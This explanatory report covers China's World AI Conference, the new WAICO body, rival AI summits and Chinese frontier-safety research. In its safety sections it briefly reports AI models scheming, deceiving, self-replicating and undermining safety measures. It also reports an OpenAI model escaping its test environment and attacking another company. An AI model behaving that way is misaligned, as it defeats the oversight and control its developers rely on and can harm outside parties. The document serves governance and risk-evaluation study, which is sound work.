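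That September, Wang Yi presented an action plan at the UN to carry out the resolution. In it, China promised ten training and seminar programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. China and Zambia then formed a group of countries at the UN to promote the subject. Zambia was also among the first to sign the WAICO agreement.

Xi made larger pledges at the 2026 conference. He pledged that over five years China would provide 5,000 places in training and seminar programmes and let 30 countries use MAZU, an AI weather-warning system. China will also develop AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

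The training pledge comes to 1,000 places a year for well over 100 developing countries, an average of fewer than ten per country, and some of the places may be in short seminars. The package does not include computing power, which many poorer countries lack most. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked in Shanghai for wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). China can easily meet the request for models because its companies already publish many of theirs. Providing computing power is harder because China itself is short of the best chips.

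There is little public evidence of what China has delivered so far. When Lin Jian presented the new pledges, he did not say how many people the earlier programmes had trained. The number of training places would not show whether anyone used the training afterwards.

China, not WAICO, made these promises, and it made them to developing countries in general. A government can send officials on a course without joining WAICO, and the regional centres will serve groups that include non-members such as Thailand and India. Membership must therefore offer something else, such as a say in the organisation's standards, a better chance at joint projects or good relations with Beijing.

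### The AI summits and the UN

The best-known alternative to the Shanghai meetings is the series of AI summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. Each summit produced a non-binding text for governments to sign or endorse, unlike the Chair's Statement in Shanghai.

| Summit | Did China back the main text? | Did the United States? | What companies promised together | Emphasis |
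|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Some leading developers agreed to let governments test new models | Frontier risk |
| Seoul, 2024 | No | Yes | 16 companies agreed to publish limits for severe risks | Safety, with innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, 2025 | Yes | No | No new joint safety promise | Access, sustainability and investment |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Data on how people use AI, and better tests in more languages | Development |

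The British government invited China to the Bletchley summit despite objections at home, and China joined 27 other countries and the EU in a declaration warning of "catastrophic" harm from frontier AI. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China reached an agreement on testing models. Later summits included more countries, and more than 80 endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but this wider support required a vaguer text with much less about catastrophic risk.

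American policy has been less consistent than Chinese policy. The United States signed in Seoul under President Biden but refused in Paris under President Trump, whose vice-president warned there against excessive regulation. It then endorsed the declaration in New Delhi a year later. Seoul's was the only declaration China did not endorse, though a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. Under these commitments, developers promised not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

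The Shanghai governance texts came with no such promises. Seventeen Chinese developers did sign safety commitments in December 2024, but through a domestic industry alliance. The summits achieved more than WAIC on this point, although they too let companies set their own limits and gave nobody the power to enforce them.

The two series have grown more alike in subject matter. The summits began with frontier risk and turned to development, while WAIC began as a trade fair and took up the dangers of frontier models in its ninth year. Given its priorities, WAICO seems likely to stay closer to the New Delhi summit's focus on development than to the Bletchley summit's focus on frontier risk.

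The UN has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies by consensus: a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess the evidence on AI, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state. Neither can make binding rules. The panel has a similar purpose to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change but is much smaller. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

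The United States and China presented rival positions at the Dialogue in Geneva the week before the Shanghai conference, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. The Chinese delegation promoted the country's cheap, open models as a public good that could reduce inequality. Most delegations at such a meeting come from countries without a frontier developer, and the Chinese position offers them an immediate benefit.

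China says WAICO will support this UN work. Asked on 17 July how the two would relate, Lin Jian stressed China's commitment to governance "under the UN framework", but described no formal link. An organisation outside the UN can move faster and choose its own agenda. It could also draw officials and money away from the UN bodies, especially when small countries cannot send people to every meeting.

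### A counterweight, a supplier or both

Analysts cited by TNW see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the EU's AI Act and the G7 process. SESEC similarly calls it a counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, which is linked to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The membership list partly supports this view. Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba, Venezuela and Myanmar are all under some form of Western sanctions and have few other sources of advanced technology. But Brazil, Senegal and Serbia already belong to the Global Partnership, and Kenya is in the network of national AI safety institutes that followed the Seoul summit. For these four countries, WAICO is an additional forum rather than a replacement for those groups.

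The commercial interpretation is better supported. Kendra Schaefer thinks cheap open models could create dependence on Chinese technology. WAICO's matching service and its work on standards could deepen that dependence. Lin Jian spoke of aligning members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. A ministry that builds its public services to standards written around Chinese products will find it expensive to switch suppliers later, even if the first model was free. SESEC compares the pattern to the Belt and Road and leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". Common interfaces can also make suppliers easier to replace, so the effect depends largely on who drafts them.

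Members give their own reasons for joining and do not see it as dependence on China. Ethiopia's technology ministry said that joining reflected its commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). This diplomatic statement gives little indication of what Ethiopia expects to receive. Kazakhstan was more specific. President Tokayev offered to host a WAICO office for Central Asia and proposed a "digital bridge" with China. An Asian diplomat, speaking to Reuters and quoted by TNW, said that China presents itself as speaking for developing countries left behind in the AI race, and that its capacity-building was gaining ground in South-East Asia.

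Among the members other than China and Russia, Brazil has the most freedom of choice. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) reports that Brazil had been deepening its talks with China on cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals in the months before it signed. The United States announced new tariffs on Brazilian goods on the day of the signing, as a Brazilian reporter pointed out at the foreign ministry's press conference. The dispute behind the tariffs gave Brazil a reason to want other partners, though the tariffs themselves cannot have caused the decision to sign, which Brazil must have prepared earlier.

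UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which gave the new organisation some legitimacy. According to Caixin Global's summary of his speech the next day, he praised China's open-source models as valuable for the world and warned that AI could repeat the digital divide between North and South. He also promoted the UN's own efforts, saying that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network for AI capacity-building and that the UN would soon propose a development fund for AI.

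Guterres also asked for standards that countries would mutually recognise for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability. WAICO's work priorities do not yet include such standards, but the Council could set up a working group on them without changing the treaty. The group would need the cooperation of Chinese developers, whose models most members are likely to use, and China is the member best placed to secure it.

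## AI safety research and warnings at the conference

Since 2024, scientists at WAIC have warned that advanced AI could help people build weapons or escape human control. Chinese institutions have also presented research there, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and a platform that tracks the risks of new models. Several Chinese developers became more careful about their releases in the second half of 2026, but there is little evidence that the conference influenced them.

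### The safety forums

On 5 July 2024, Concordia AI held a Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum at the conference. The researchers on its first panel agreed that existing alignment methods could not ensure that models were safe. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, stressed how easily hostile inputs defeat those methods. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried about systems that copy or improve themselves. Testing specialists called current safety evaluations insufficient and ad hoc.

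The speakers differed over what to do. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, wanted 10% of AI research and development to go to safety, while the legal scholar Ji Weidong supported one third. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who sat on the UN's AI advisory body, criticised regulation based on levels of risk and said that China was pursuing a "value-based" strategy. The Shanghai Declaration had called the day before for a testing system based on risk levels.

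Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wanted the UN to set up a central AI office. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thought a high-level agreement would take longer and argued for "safety in parallel", in which Chinese and American experts first compare their practices.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) counts 16 forums on safety and governance among more than 100 at the 2025 conference, up from 15 in 2024. But safety now had a place in one of the two plenary sessions. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) organised that session. Universities, research institutes and think tanks had launched this network in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' national AI safety institutes. Huo Fupeng, an official at the planning ministry, told the session that they had launched it "with the support of the government".

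Two of the Chinese warnings in 2025 came from people close to policymaking. Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, said that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond people's ability to predict and control it. Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, warned of misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both probably have more influence in Beijing than a foreign prize-winner making the same points.

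Concordia AI held its own forum again in 2025 and co-hosted a closed workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. In 2026 it added AI agents to the forum's title. The 2026 speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, the American social scientist Alondra Nelson, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. They discussed open weights, recursive self-improvement and global governance. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, cannot recall them or stop others from removing the safeguards. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could leave less time to notice problems.

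Three of the five set out their priorities elsewhere at the conference:

- Bengio called for mandatory safety verification, standard risk management and a fair distribution of the gains from AI, according to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference Committee.
- Xue argued that the question was no longer whether to govern AI but how to do it in practice, as the Institute for AI International Governance's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) reports.
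- Zhou treated safety as an engineering problem and presented a single process for testing models and agents throughout their development.

Bengio's first demand is the hardest to combine with open weights because it would require verification before release. Zhou's continuous testing can find faults after release, but the developer could not correct the copies that others have already downloaded.

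CnAISDA held a closed evening workshop on frontier AI and critical infrastructure on 18 July 2026, with more than 70 participants from China and abroad. Andrew Yao opened it by naming three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". Other speakers presented a comparison of national AI capabilities, a set of safety benchmarks and a model for rating the maturity of an organisation's safety work. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) mentions no talk on power grids, banks or telephone networks, so the workshop seems to have focused more on general testing than its title suggests.

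### Hinton's speech and the Shanghai Consensus

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on neural networks, gave a keynote at the 2025 conference. He compared today's AI to a charming pet tiger cub whose owner needs to be sure it will not kill anyone when it grows up. The owner can give the cub away, but Hinton thought people would not give up AI, because it is too useful. He thought they must therefore learn to train it never to want to harm them.

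He proposed an international network of safety institutes to work on this. He argued that governments would not help each other with cyberattacks or weapons, but that none of them wants AI to take power from people. They could share methods for making AI benevolent without revealing how to make it cleverer.

The two kinds of knowledge may not be so easy to separate. Training models on human feedback, for example, grew partly out of safety research and also made chatbots much more useful. A government might therefore withhold a safety technique for commercial or military reasons. But the idea could still work for narrower matters, such as tests for deception.

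Hinton had spent the days before the conference at the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that end in joint statements. The Safe AI Forum ran the fourth meeting with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. In the resulting "Shanghai Consensus", the scientists asked frontier developers to give assurances that their systems were safe. They also called for investment in systems that are safe by design and for verifiable global red lines on AI behaviour, which would need governments to agree.

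The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Xue, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the US-based Center for AI Safety and advises Elon Musk's company xAI. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, was one of the few signatories named by Concordia AI who helped run an AI developer. Earlier IDAIS statements had treated the dangers as mostly in the future, but this one warned that some existing systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' safety measures.

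The next dialogue, in London in April 2026, dealt with people using AI to carry out attacks. Participants warned that groups with little technical skill might acquire some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Threats to infrastructure then featured prominently at WAIC 2026, including in the Chair's Statement. This may partly be because several people attend both meetings, but recent AI models had also made the danger obvious to anyone working in cybersecurity.

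### The AI-45° Law

Zhou Bowen introduced the best-known Chinese idea about frontier safety, the "45-degree law", to the public at WAIC in 2024. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a position paper by researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua, set it out that December. The idea is drawn as a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other. Balanced progress follows the 45-degree line, where every gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety. A model below the line is more capable than it is safe. The "law" is a principle for developers to follow, not a scientific or legal law.

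The paper also proposes a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most things people can. The model for it is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which rises from seeing patterns, through predicting what an action will do, to imagining what would have happened otherwise. The ladder has three layers:

1. **Approximate alignment** covers training that brings a model's behaviour roughly into line with human values.
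2. **The intervenable layer** covers ways for people to inspect a system's reasoning and correct it while it works.
3. **The reflectable layer** covers systems that can examine their own reasoning and consider how a different choice would have turned out.

The ladder comes with five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. They indicate which kinds of behaviour need to be reliable as AI works more independently.

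A basic problem with the graph is that capability and safety have no common unit. A developer can measure capability by the share of programming tasks a model completes, and safety by the share of harmful requests it refuses, but ten percentage points on one test are not obviously equal to ten on the other. The angle also depends on the scales. If a team scores both qualities from 0 to 100 and then rescales capability to run from 0 to 50, progress that followed the 45-degree line now rises at about 63 degrees, so safety appears to be improving faster than capability even though the model is the same.

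Wang Yingchun, also of the laboratory, told the 2024 forum that capability and safety should advance at a ratio of about 1:1. At the same forum, Zhang Ya-Qin and Ji Weidong supported devoting a tenth and a third of research to safety, respectively, both less than an equal split. Spending could be used to compare capability and safety work, but equal spending would not guarantee equal progress, since a safety problem may be harder to solve than the capability problem that created it.

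The rule is still useful as a reminder to do safety work early, and Huo Fupeng cited it at the 2025 plenary as a leading Chinese example. But a developer needs something more definite to decide whether to release a particular model.

### Red lines and risk scores

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which uses thresholds instead of a scale. A yellow line gives early warning that a model is approaching a serious danger, and a red line marks risk the developer should not accept. Below the yellow line, in the green zone, routine deployment and monitoring are enough. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and limit deployment. Beyond the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

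The framework covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Researchers tested 18 models for the accompanying technical report, and none crossed a red line. No model reached the yellow zone for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most did for persuasion. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, reached the yellow zone for deception or self-replication. The researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

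These results were mildly reassuring in mid-2025, but the strongest models of 2026 are far more capable, especially at finding and exploiting software flaws. More recent tests of loss of control are less reassuring. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a Shanghai safety laboratory with links to Fudan University examined five leading open-weight models and found that the basic ingredients for loss of control were already appearing.

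A single round of tests also goes out of date quickly, which is the reason for Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It gives models a risk index in each of four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. The index evidently reflects safeguards as well as ability, because the GPT and Claude families, which include some of the most capable models, scored consistently low on the first version. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* gives the rise over one year in the highest index that any model had reached:

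| Area | Rise in the highest risk index |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |
| Loss of control | 50% |

In some areas, scores for the models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and MiniMax peaked early and then fell, so a developer can lower its score. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched the platform's second version at WAIC on 19 July. By August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold".

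The jump coincided with a new version of the platform, so a change in the tests or the formula could account for part of it. The direction still matches what developers were reporting that summer about their own models' cyber abilities. A high index does not mean that a model has caused harm.

Chinese researchers are publishing more on these subjects. Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The comparison is rough because it covers only two months. Most of the research groups are at universities and have little say over what companies release.

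### From warnings to practice

Visitors to the 2026 conference came away with different impressions of how seriously China takes AI safety. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin found that leading developers generally treated safety as obeying rules and largely left loss of control out of their priorities, while regulators still cared mainly about controlling information. Several people told Graylin that American chip restrictions made safety worse, because developers short of computing power do less testing. This may be true, but companies that want the chips also have an interest in making this argument.

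In the same collection, Paul Triolo saw a "major evolution in thinking" since 2025 and a network of institutions with real technical skill. He and Graylin can both be right, because Graylin was mostly describing companies and regulators and Triolo was describing research institutes.

Four weeks after the conference, the Beijing developer Zhipu introduced GLM-5.3, a model with strong programming and cybersecurity skills. In *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, 吕 (2026) reported for the business outlet Yicai that Zhipu and more than ten security teams had used Zhipu's models to find 2,436 flaws in 269 real software projects and had begun submitting them to China's national vulnerability databases. The company held back the weights until 28 August and spent two extra weeks on safety evaluation because of the model's cyber abilities, according to the technology news report *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*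 (IT之家, 2026).

The delay shows that a Chinese company was willing to give up a little speed for safety. The licence is less impressive, because it requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in yearly turnover that want to offer the model as a service. A small criminal group could download the model without any review.

Other companies followed with similar steps. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests of frontier risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed. Such steps had been rare. An analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026 found that developers had published safety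 reports for only 3.6%, or about 31.

The companies' actions resemble what speakers in Shanghai had asked for, particularly the outside testing. But neither 吕 nor IT之家 mentions WAIC as a reason for Zhipu's caution, and there are other good explanations. Zhipu had already signed the safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model had started a debate about who should have access to such systems, and an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and attacked another company. Developers that want foreign customers also have a commercial reason to look responsible. Alibaba's decision may have had little to do with safety, since heads of other Chinese laboratories told Graylin that its more closed approach was a business choice.

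The conference's influence is easier to trace in research and voluntary promises. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework developed the yellow and red lines that Zhou had suggested at WAIC 2024. At the 2025 plenary, CnAISDA released a new version of the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had made the previous December. Five more companies, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo, had joined by then, and the new text added a promise to share risk-assessment experience internationally. But the published summaries of how companies carry out the commitments were too generic to show whether any company had changed its practices.

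Government rules are harder to connect with WAIC. China's guidance on AI agents came out in May 2026, and its rules on AI companions, which ban virtual partners for minors, took effect on 15 July, two days before the conference opened, as Sixth Tone notes, so the 2026 conference cannot have caused either. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 followed in September and explicitly added loss of control. Such a document normally takes months to prepare, and the experts who advise officials often also speak at WAIC. The conference may therefore show where policy is heading without influencing it much.

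The courts may give companies a stronger incentive to run safety tests. Under an opinion from the Supreme People's Court, a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault, but an official commentary says that developers and providers have a higher duty of care when a system is more autonomous, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. A company that had skipped a standard safety test would then find it harder to defend itself.

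None of this has made Beijing willing to slow down. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that countries jointly pace frontier development, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). Lian Jye Su, an analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Later that month, however, the Chinese and American governments agreed to hold regular AI talks and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The agreement is closer to Sheehan's "safety in parallel" than to the verifiable red lines of the Shanghai Consensus.

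China also has no single body clearly in charge of frontier safety. Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026) raises the question of whether the internet regulator, the planning ministry or a new agency will take on the job. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills to test frontier models, but it also develops its own, and Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access to a competitor's model before release. The laboratory can test an open-weight model once the weights are public, but by then the developer cannot take them back.
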